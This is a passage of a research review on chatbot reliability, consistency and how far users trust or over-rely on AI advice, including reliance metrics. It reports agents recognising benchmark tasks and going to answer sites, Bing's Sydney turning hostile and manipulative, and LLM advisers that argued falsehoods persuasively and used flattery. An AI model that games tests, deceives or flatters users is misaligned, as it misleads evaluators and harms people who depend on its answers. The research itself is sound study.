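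The evidence is limited because the team used only two sets of tasks and ran each with only one set of supporting software. Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are in a test than they do in ordinary use. In early runs, some folder names revealed that the task came from GAIA, and some agents went straight to websites that held the answers. The team has since removed the name and blocked the main sites, but a model could still recognise a test by subtler signs.

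### Simple questions asked sixteen times

The newest models in the Princeton study date from mid-2026, and there are stronger ones now. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them more recent, on 544 questions that need no tools. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, which might rename the people involved or rearrange the objects in a picture. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if all sixteen of its answers are correct, four for each question.

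The five best models, which got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right, passed an average of 86 percent of families. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92 percent. Small differences in single answers became large ones over sixteen answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families.

Some of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on one try. If its errors fell at random, it would get sixteen answers right in a row only 70 percent of the time. It did much better than that because its errors clustered on a few questions. Allowing it four tries raised its score only to 97.9 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore close to Agent A, with a small set of questions that it gets wrong every time.

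Weaker models look more like Agent B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right 69 percent of the time with one try and 84 percent with four, but it passed only 19 percent of families. Averaged over all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six attempts, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Users would have a hard time finding these weak spots. When one of the 12 best models failed on a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone might check that a chatbot can count the keys in three photographs and then trust it with a fourth. The three successes are real evidence, but the fourth photograph may show two overlapping keys, and partly hidden objects repeatedly caused errors.

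How much a model reasons before it answers also made a large difference. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63 percent of families instead of 81 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35 percent instead of 68 percent. Both models could still solve nearly every family at least once, so a company that reduced reasoning to save money would make its chatbot less dependable without much reducing what it can do.

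These percentages exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. They also don't show that people would do better. Individual people were right 91 percent of the time on the original questions, and their consistency is unknown because each person answered a question only once.

### Advice that contradicts itself

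Most requests to chatbots have no single short answer that can be marked right or wrong. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for digital security advice from real conversations and put each to five models ten times. Three models then scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a checklist of what a good answer should contain.

Claude Opus 4.7 was asked whether HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, makes a site safe. Two of its answers scored 9 or more, but one said that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, while the other said that it guarantees only encryption. In another case, two highly rated answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the default permissions for files on a Linux computer, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data. Scoring with the checklist could not reveal such conflicts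 because each answer was scored separately, and a user who asks only once cannot detect them either.

Such conflicts were uncommon. By the researchers' measure, the three commercial models answered between 92 and 97 percent of the questions consistently. That measure is somewhat generous because it averages over all 45 pairs of answers to a question, which can hide a few contradictory pairs. Llama 4 was the most consistent model, at 97.4 percent, but it also gave the worst advice. For example, it told users that Google Workspace can automatically delete inactive accounts, which is false.

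Some models answer questions about values more consistently than people do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave matching answers to reworded versions of a question about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so every time. The ninth, Scout, repeated its answers to identical questions about 93 percent of the time, but contradicted itself about 21 percent of the time when responding to opposite statements about personality, as a person would by agreeing that they were both outgoing and shy. Testing Scout only by repeating questions would therefore have made it seem more coherent than it was.

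### What happens in long conversations

A model rereads the conversation each time it replies, so its own earlier answers become part of the input. An early mistake or change of tone can therefore lead to more of the same in later replies. The best-known case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recounts, in long conversations in early 2023 it sometimes became hostile or declared its love for users, and it tried to persuade one of them to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

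In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took instructions that models could carry out when given all at once, and had a simulated user reveal them bit by bit. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39 percent. The models' best attempts became only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details early and then build on those guesses. Newer models may do better, but the set-up resembles how people use chatbots, since few people give complete instructions in their first message.

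A model's character can shift as well. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of three open-weight models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role of helpful assistant. In simulated conversations, the models stayed in that role when the topic was coding but drifted from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature. If commercial chatbots behave the same way, people who depend on a chatbot's manner are more likely than most to see it change.

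### Changes from month to month

All of these tests hold the model fixed, which a chatbot's users cannot do. A provider can replace the model behind a name, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that this may happen silently. The provider can also rewrite the system prompt. Either change can alter the answers to an identical request.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, first drew wide attention to changes between versions of the same AI system, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy on one set of questions, about whether a number was prime, fell from 84 to 51 percent. The researchers attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have reflected a change in how the model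 responded to prompts more than a loss of ability, although many people took the result as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The distinction would have made little practical difference to someone who had built a routine around the March version.

More recent measurements mostly compare versions with different names, and they show large changes over short periods. The share of Kelly and colleagues' families that the model passed rose from 50 to 74 percent between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and from 83 to 92 percent between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are averages, so they can rise even when a model gets worse at a particular task that a user relies on. The Princeton team recommends repeating the same tests at regular intervals, which would show whether a service had changed without notice.

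## How do users come to expect steady behaviour?

Most users judge a chatbot by its past answers, but a short run of good ones is weaker evidence than it feels. If someone checks 20 answers and finds no mistakes, the 95 percent upper bound on the chatbot's error rate is still about 14 percent, because a chatbot with that error rate would have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 20 right (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). The true rate may be far lower, but 20 answers are too few to show that.

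After n answers without an error, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n. Bringing it below 5 percent takes 59 correct answers, and bringing it below 1 percent takes 299. Few people check that many, but it is still sensible for them to expect the next answer to be right. After 20 correct answers, someone who initially thought every error rate equally likely should put the chance of an error on the next answer at one in 22. That risk is acceptable when choosing a film, but not when filing a tax return.

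The bound applies only to questions similar to the first 20, so good answers about recipes don't establish a bound for questions about tax. Users have to decide which questions count as similar, and they tend to do this as they would if a person were answering.

### From one task to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured what people conclude about one question after seeing a model answer another. They call this the human generalization function. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The team collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

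For most random pairs of questions, seeing how an LLM answered one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When their estimates did change, the pattern was regular enough for a small language model to learn. According to that model, people revise their estimate 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a right one. Many people would doubt the LLM on metabolism after a wrong answer in chemistry, but a right answer about a television sitcom would not change what they expected of its arithmetic. Failure on an easy question would change what they expected on a hard one, but success would hardly affect it.

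It is reasonable to infer that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, and that someone who answers a question correctly can answer a very similar one. These inferences were wrong for the largest version of Llama 2, which worked out a figure in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football team, then lost track in a question with almost the same wording.

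Such gaps can make a more capable model worse in use. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it does not, and h is the share of the user's questions that are x. An ordinary test fixes the questions in advance, but in this formula they depend on what the user believes the model can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user may conclude that the second model is good at mathematics and give it equal amounts of all three subjects, and it would then get a third of the questions wrong.

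When Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well they matched people's expectations, GPT-4 did best for a user willing to rely on any answer more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who wanted to be 99 percent sure. The second result is weak because the eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the team estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using predictions of people's beliefs rather than their actual beliefs. The models are also long out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on them. The best models of late 2026 still fail on some questions that closely resemble ones they get right every time.

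One of the main assumptions people carry over from humans to machines is that what is hard for people is hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this "human projection". The study used 414 school mathematics problems, of which ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) solved 82 percent and the average person 67 percent. How hard people found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. Yet the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. As problems got harder, their predictions fell about half as steeply as those of another group, who predicted a random person's results, so they had partly allowed for the difference between ChatGPT and people. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

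Projection persisted even after a good deal of practice. In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had solved it correctly. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity will infer that an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones, and will give it every problem.

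How often participants ended up giving the AI all the problems depended on how it was presented. When it had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34 percent did so. When the researchers presented it as a "black box" with no human touches, 15 percent did. The mistake lowered the expected score only slightly in this case. Over ten problems of each kind, the best policy would get about 14 of the 20 right, handing everything to the AI about 13, and never using it only 10.

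*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A run of successes at one task therefore raises users' expectations for tasks they haven't seen the agent do.

### Does trust grow with experience?

In the delegation experiment, people learned after every decision whether the answer was right, but chatbot users often don't get this feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much the feedback matters in four experiments with a common design.

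Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, one question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were so hard that students got only about half right, which is no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually an LLM, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

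The table gives the share of participants who switched in that last conversation:

| Experiment | Participant's view of the last question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | Confident and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | Confident and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |
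| 4, with feedback, AI adviser | Confident, correct half the time | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, with feedback, human adviser | Confident, correct half the time | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, which researchers call ground-truth feedback. The adviser's record made a clear difference, but 61 percent of participants let the adviser change their minds even after it had been wrong four times out of four. About 40 percent would have switched by chance, since they were unsure of the last question. The participants who saw all four errors did notice them, and rated the adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability.

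The 128 students in experiment 2 got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. Because the first two experiments had run at different times, the researchers recruited 420 new students for experiment 3 and decided at random who would get feedback. They also made persuasion harder by having the adviser, in the last conversation, argue against a correct answer that the participant had given with about 95 percent confidence. With feedback, 67 percent gave in to an adviser that had always been right and 21 percent to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 38 percent gave in to the adviser that had always been right and 48 percent to the one that had always been wrong, a gap small enough to be chance.

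Participants without feedback could partly tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81 percent of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48 percent if it was arguing for a false claim. They rejected many false claims but did not hold them against the adviser later. At the end of experiment 2, they even said that the adviser with the bad record had been wrong more often than the one with the good record, yet this awareness had not affected how readily they followed it. Operators in the gauge experiments showed a similar gap between what they said about a machine and how they watched it.

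Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisers using 386 adults recruited online, some of whom played the adviser. Everyone taking advice got feedback. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. After four confirmed successes, the AI persuaded 90 percent, which was not a significant rise. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

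If so, Muir's account needs changing. In that account, people develop faith in a machine only after it has seemed predictable and then dependable, whereas participants in these experiments seem to have started near the end of that sequence.

The study's own data suggest a more moderate conclusion. The figure of 83 percent is somewhat inflated, because the adviser argued for the truth in four out of five of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones. Among conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, a good record raised the AI's success from 74 to 90 percent. This comparison was unplanned and its result only just reached significance, but a similar rise appears in experiment 3. Among people sure of their own answer, persuasion rose from 38 to 67 percent when feedback confirmed an adviser's successes, and fell from 48 to 21 percent when it confirmed an adviser's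 failures. Feedback also showed participants that some of their own confident answers had been wrong, which might have made them easier to persuade, but people with the bad adviser learned this too and followed its advice less. Experience can therefore build reliance, as long as people find out how the advice turned out and did not already accept nearly all of it.

The participants had probably used chatbots before. ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users by 2025, and 94 percent of those with the AI adviser in experiment 4 realised it was an AI. Their trust in the first conversation may have come from months of using other systems. If so, Muir was right that trust comes from experience, but people now trust a new chatbot because of their experience with earlier ones.

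A good record helped human advisers only a little, raising their success from 45 percent with a mixed record to 51 percent with a perfect one. One explanation Jones and colleagues offer is that people think of an LLM as more deterministic than a person, and so treat its past behaviour as a better guide to its future behaviour. If that is right, users expect steadiness from a chatbot because it is a machine, even though a language model draws its words partly at random. The other explanation is that human advisers may have lost credit for correct answers because they often argued for them badly, with made-up claims such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

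The 48 percent figure does not measure how often everyday chatbots mislead people. Normal assistants are not instructed to argue for false answers, and the researchers chose tricky questions and did not pay participants for correct answers. Five short conversations are also very different from a year of daily use. The effect of feedback is the more useful result because the researchers found it twice, once with random assignment. Outside a laboratory, feedback is often late or unclear. For example, a person who rewrites a CV on a chatbot's advice and hears nothing from ten employers cannot tell whether the advice was bad.

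### Do visible contradictions make users more careful?

Even without feedback, a user can notice when a chatbot contradicts itself. In the gauge experiments, people watched a machine more closely when its success rate visibly rose and fell, so contradictions might also make users more watchful.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. One participant noticed ChatGPT giving different answers to simple questions and said this made them trust it less. Others grew more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer, which is justified only if the model's errors vary from run to run.

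The team then ran an experiment with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and participants did not find out when. Some of its responses included an explanation, some included links to sources, some had both and some had neither. These figures show how often people agreed with Theta:

| Theta's response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
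|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who clicked got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not, though people who click may be more careful in general.

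Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70 percent of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. But the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. ChatGPT produced them unprompted when the researchers used it to write the explanations, so the wrong answers to those three questions may have been easier to spot for other reasons.

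In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of consistency from that of correctness. They gave 604 people the same task and randomly assigned consistent or contradictory versions of both the right and the wrong answers. Agreement was 85 percent with consistent responses and 62 percent with contradictory ones. Visible contradictions make people more careful but not always more accurate, because half of the contradictory responses had the right answer, and people who rejected one of those were under-relying on Theta.

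Before the task, most participants had watched a short video that presented LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions. Chen and colleagues expected the videos to affect reliance, but on average they did not. People agreed with Theta about 75 percent of the time whichever video they saw, or if they saw none. The one exception was that people who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57 percent of the responses that contradicted themselves. A reminder of how the technology works may have made them more willing to believe that a contradiction was a real fault.

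Contradictions between separate answers have a similar effect, at least when a user can see them side by side. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. When all the passages agreed with each other but contradicted the person's first answer, 54 of 57 people switched to the AI's answer. When three passages conflicted, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Of the 19 people who started with the right answer and saw only wrong passages, 18 gave it up. That figure probably overstates how gullible they were, because the final question was part of a reading test and some may have been reporting what the passages said.

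Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI, and they improved people's understanding of the text when there were two passages but not three. Lee and colleagues suggest that a manageable conflict makes people read more closely. With three passages, people could take the easier option of going with the majority, and one participant said they were confident because Germany had come up in two of the three.

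A contradiction in an AI system's explanation is a good reason to doubt its answer, but the absence of one is little reassurance. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the explanations contained contradictions for three of Theta's 12 wrong answers and none of its 12 right ones, so a contradiction always meant that Theta was wrong. But because the other nine wrong answers had consistent explanations, a consistent explanation lowered the chance of an error only from 50 to 43 percent.

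### Fluency, persona and flattery

A chatbot's manner also shapes what people expect from it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which readers trusted text more when it was fluent and well organised, whether or not it was true. Readers also trusted answers more when they included references, even invented ones, until they looked the references up.

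Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that arguing for an answer persuades people more than just stating it. In experiment 3, half of the students had no conversation and saw only a line, supposedly from an AI assistant, stating which answer was correct. This changed 17 percent of minds, compared with 42 percent for a conversation. LLMs arguing for a wrong answer made false statements in 94 percent of conversations. False arguments worked practically as well as true ones on people who were about 50 percent confident in their own answer, while true arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90 percent confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is when false arguments work best.

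Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Paying attention to the particular argument seems to have protected people best, but that is tiring to keep up over a year of use.

The evidence on persona is mixed. In the delegation experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, giving an AI a name and a typing effect more than doubled the share of people who handed it every problem, from 15 to 34 percent. But presenting LLMs as companions did not make people follow Theta more. In a separate study of 470 people, Chen and colleagues found that the companion video led viewers to credit LLMs with more thoughts and feelings, but these viewers trusted LLMs' output less than viewers of the tool video did. A human-like persona may therefore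 affect how people generalise about an AI more than how much they trust it, because someone who thinks of it as a person expects its abilities to be related in the way a person's are.

None of these experiments tested whether it matters that a persona stays the same from week to week, so its effect on long-term users can only be inferred. People who deal with a steady, even-tempered colleague usually draw a conclusion about that colleague's character, which gives them good reason to expect the same behaviour in future. A chatbot that greets its user in the same cheerful way every morning invites the same conclusion. But its tone can stay constant even when its accuracy changes a lot, because a developer can train the model to use that tone or request it in the system prompt.

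Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues looked for in their transcripts, flattery was the one most associated with successful persuasion. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the LLM's opening message flattered the participant, after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. That would raise a 60 percent chance to nearly 80 percent. This is a correlation, and the LLM may have flattered people who already seemed likely to be persuaded. Flattery was also clearly not essential. GPT-5, the adviser in experiment 4, was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8 percent of conversations on comparable questions, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5.

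### When an error drives people away

People sometimes trust a computer less than its record deserves, often after seeing it make an error. Researchers call this "algorithm aversion". For example, a person might stop using a route planner that beats their own judgment nine days out of ten because it sent them down a closed road on the tenth.

Dreyfuss and Raux found something close to this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. The researchers collected real misunderstandings and paired answers to the same question that parents had rated equally useless. In each pair, one misunderstanding was the kind a person might make and the other was not. In an example the researchers invented, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the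 car to install it, or a discussion of the best baby food.

About 900 parents and expectant parents saw either the understandable errors or the odd ones. Both kinds lowered their trust in Dewey, but the odd ones lowered it 75 percent more. When offered a link to the chatbot or to some articles, 49 percent of those who had seen understandable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen odd ones. Only about 15 people in the first group and six in the second went on to use it, so the effect on actual use is uncertain.

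The parents' reasoning was reasonable. If a doctor answered a question about car seats by talking about baby food, a parent would be right to look for another doctor. But this reasoning misled them here because Dewey's odd errors were not a sign that its other answers were bad. The parents also saw only failures, while a regular user would have seen many good answers too.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all from Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that LLMs sometimes produce. Among those who used LLMs, 49 percent said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent that it had fallen slightly and 31 percent that it had fallen a lot. A few had not known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one of them wrote. Others had come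 to trust the model for small things but not for important ones. Self-reports like these cannot show whether people changed what they did, and some participants in experiment 1 followed their adviser even though they rated it as unreliable.

Human projection may explain why parents gave up on Dewey after a few bad answers while most students kept following an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. The students' adviser failed on questions that most people get wrong and gave a plausible argument, so it could still seem like a clever person making ordinary mistakes. Dewey made odd mistakes that no competent person would make. If this is right, people react more to whether a system's failures look human than to how often it fails. As chatbots get better at sounding reasonable when they are wrong, their errors will put fewer people off.

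Aversion to an AI system can also persist after its cause is gone. A parent who stops using Dewey after one strange answer will not see the good answers that might have changed their mind, or find out if a later version stops making that kind of mistake.

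## How is over-reliance measured?

People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system predict their behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the system's recommendations, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that ties each claim in a chatbot's answer to evidence from research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Most researchers who study over-reliance therefore measure behaviour. Their main difficulty is that someone who agrees with an AI system may already have held that view.

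### First answer, advice, final answer

Research on advice between people offers a way around this difficulty. In a judge-advisor system, a person called the judge answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. Eckhardt and colleagues trace this design to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. In studies of AI, the AI system is the advisor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's.

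For questions with fixed options, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common measures:

Agreement = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

Switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice

Agreement, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's, doesn't take into account the user's answer before seeing the AI's. A doctor who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway counts as relying on a program that gives the same diagnosis. The switch fraction leaves such cases out because it is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. But it counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right.

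For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone guesses that 40 people attended a meeting, an AI system estimates 60, and the person settles on 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75, because the person moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The weight is 0.75 whether 58 people attended, in which case the advice helped, or 42 did, in which case it made the estimate much worse. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first guess. Averages can also mislead, because someone who fully adopts the advice half the time and ignores it otherwise has the same average, 0.5, as someone who always moves halfway.

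Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that depend on who was right:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A perfect user would score 1 on both ratios. The ratios omit cases where the advice matched the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical reason for using the first answer, because it matters whether bad advice persuaded a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or matched a mistake the doctor had already made.

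Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. The program that advised them was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers picked reviews on which it was right only half the time. When it gave no explanation, people adopted right advice in 30 percent of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in 72 percent. They therefore followed wrong advice 28 percent of the time, almost as often as right advice, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice was. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

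When the program highlighted the words behind its verdict, people followed 39 percent of its correct advice and 31 percent of its wrong advice. This suggests they could partly tell the two apart, although the rise in relative AI reliance barely reached statistical significance. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance mean little in isolation. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first and lowered the second, as one would expect if people had simply become more willing to follow any advice.

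### Two groups and 100 decisions

An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. Two groups judge whether the same 100 reviews are real or fake. Both get advice from the same program, which judges 70 of them correctly.

| First answer and advice | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 40 |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 15, of which 6 switch | 30, of which 18 switch |
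| First answer right, advice wrong | 15, of which 3 switch | 20, of which 8 switch |
| Both wrong | 15 | 10 |

Nobody changes an answer that already matches the advice. The measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 70 | 60 |
| Agreement | 79% | 76% |
| Switch fraction | 30% (9 of 30) | 52% (26 of 50) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
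| Relative AI reliance | 40% (6 of 15) | 60% (18 of 30) |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% (12 of 15) | 60% (12 of 20) |
| Right final answers | 73 | 70 |

When a task has only two options and the advice differs from a person's first answer, the weight of advice is 1 if they switch and 0 if they don't, so its average over these cases equals the switch fraction.

Group A relies on the program slightly more than Group B when measured by agreement, but much less when measured by the switch fraction. Both groups accepted 18 errors, but Group A's members had already made 15 of theirs, compared with 10 for Group B. Group A is better at resisting wrong advice, and Group B is better at adopting right advice.

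Schemmer and colleagues also suggest that reliance is appropriate only if the final answers are better than those of both the people alone and the AI alone. Group A meets this standard, with 73 right answers against 70 for the people alone and 70 for the AI alone. Group B does not, because it only equals the AI's 70, even though advice added ten right answers to its score and only three to Group A's.

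Some studies report a single percentage that counts both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice as successes. This favours people who agree with everything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), someone who accepted all of the program's advice would score 70 percent without reading a review. Explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the higher score to mean that explanations helped people recognise errors.

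*To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether practice at finding an AI system's faults would improve people's reliance on it. The change was clearer in relative AI reliance, which fell from 38 to 30 percent, than in agreement, which fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Relative self-reliance fell from 64 to 61 percent. On these averages, people followed 30 percent of right advice and 39 percent of wrong advice after the practice.

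Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 8 reported the switch fraction. Two experiments that both report "more reliance" may therefore have found quite different things.

### Following too often, or following the wrong answers

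If people in an experiment accept many wrong answers from an AI, they might be following it too often, or they might be following it about as often as they should but on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not separate these two problems, which need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is could correct how often they follow it, but to follow it on the right questions they need some way to judge individual answers.

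Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same question and both answers, and always makes the better bet. Over-reliance means following the AI more often than this ideal decision-maker would. The framework uses four average scores:

- R₀ is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it.
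- R is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the real people did, but can choose when.
- B is the real people's score.

The gap between R and B then splits into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

In the invented example, suppose the ideal decision-maker always knows which of two conflicting answers is right. For Group A, R is 85, because both the person and the program were wrong on the other 15 reviews. R₀ is 70. The group followed the program in nine of its 30 disagreements, and if it had chosen those nine well, it would have had 79 right answers. Its reliance loss is (85 − 79) / 15 = 0.40, and its discrimination loss is (79 − 73) / 15 = 0.40.

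For Group B, R is 90, R₀ is 70 and Rₘ is 86. Its reliance loss is (90 − 86) / 20 = 0.20 and its discrimination loss is (86 − 70) / 20 = 0.80. Each of the group's eight bad switches lost it two answers, because it gave up a right answer and used up a switch that could have corrected a wrong one.

Both groups accepted 18 wrong answers, yet in this framework both relied on the program too little. Group A followed the program in 30 percent of disagreements, when the ideal was 50 percent. Group B followed it in 52 percent, when the ideal was 60 percent, so a campaign to make Group B more suspicious of AI would have addressed the wrong problem.

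Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalyzed data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the US law school entrance test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but this accounted for very little of their lost performance, nearly all of which came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

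In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI judged hotel reviews so much better than people did that always following it was more accurate than almost every group, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together. It still showed that telling people the AI's accuracy left a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review did, with a similar reliance loss.

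Scoring reliance by what is at stake also keeps close calls from counting as serious errors. If a person and an AI are equally likely to be right, it makes no difference which one the person follows, so the reliance loss is zero.

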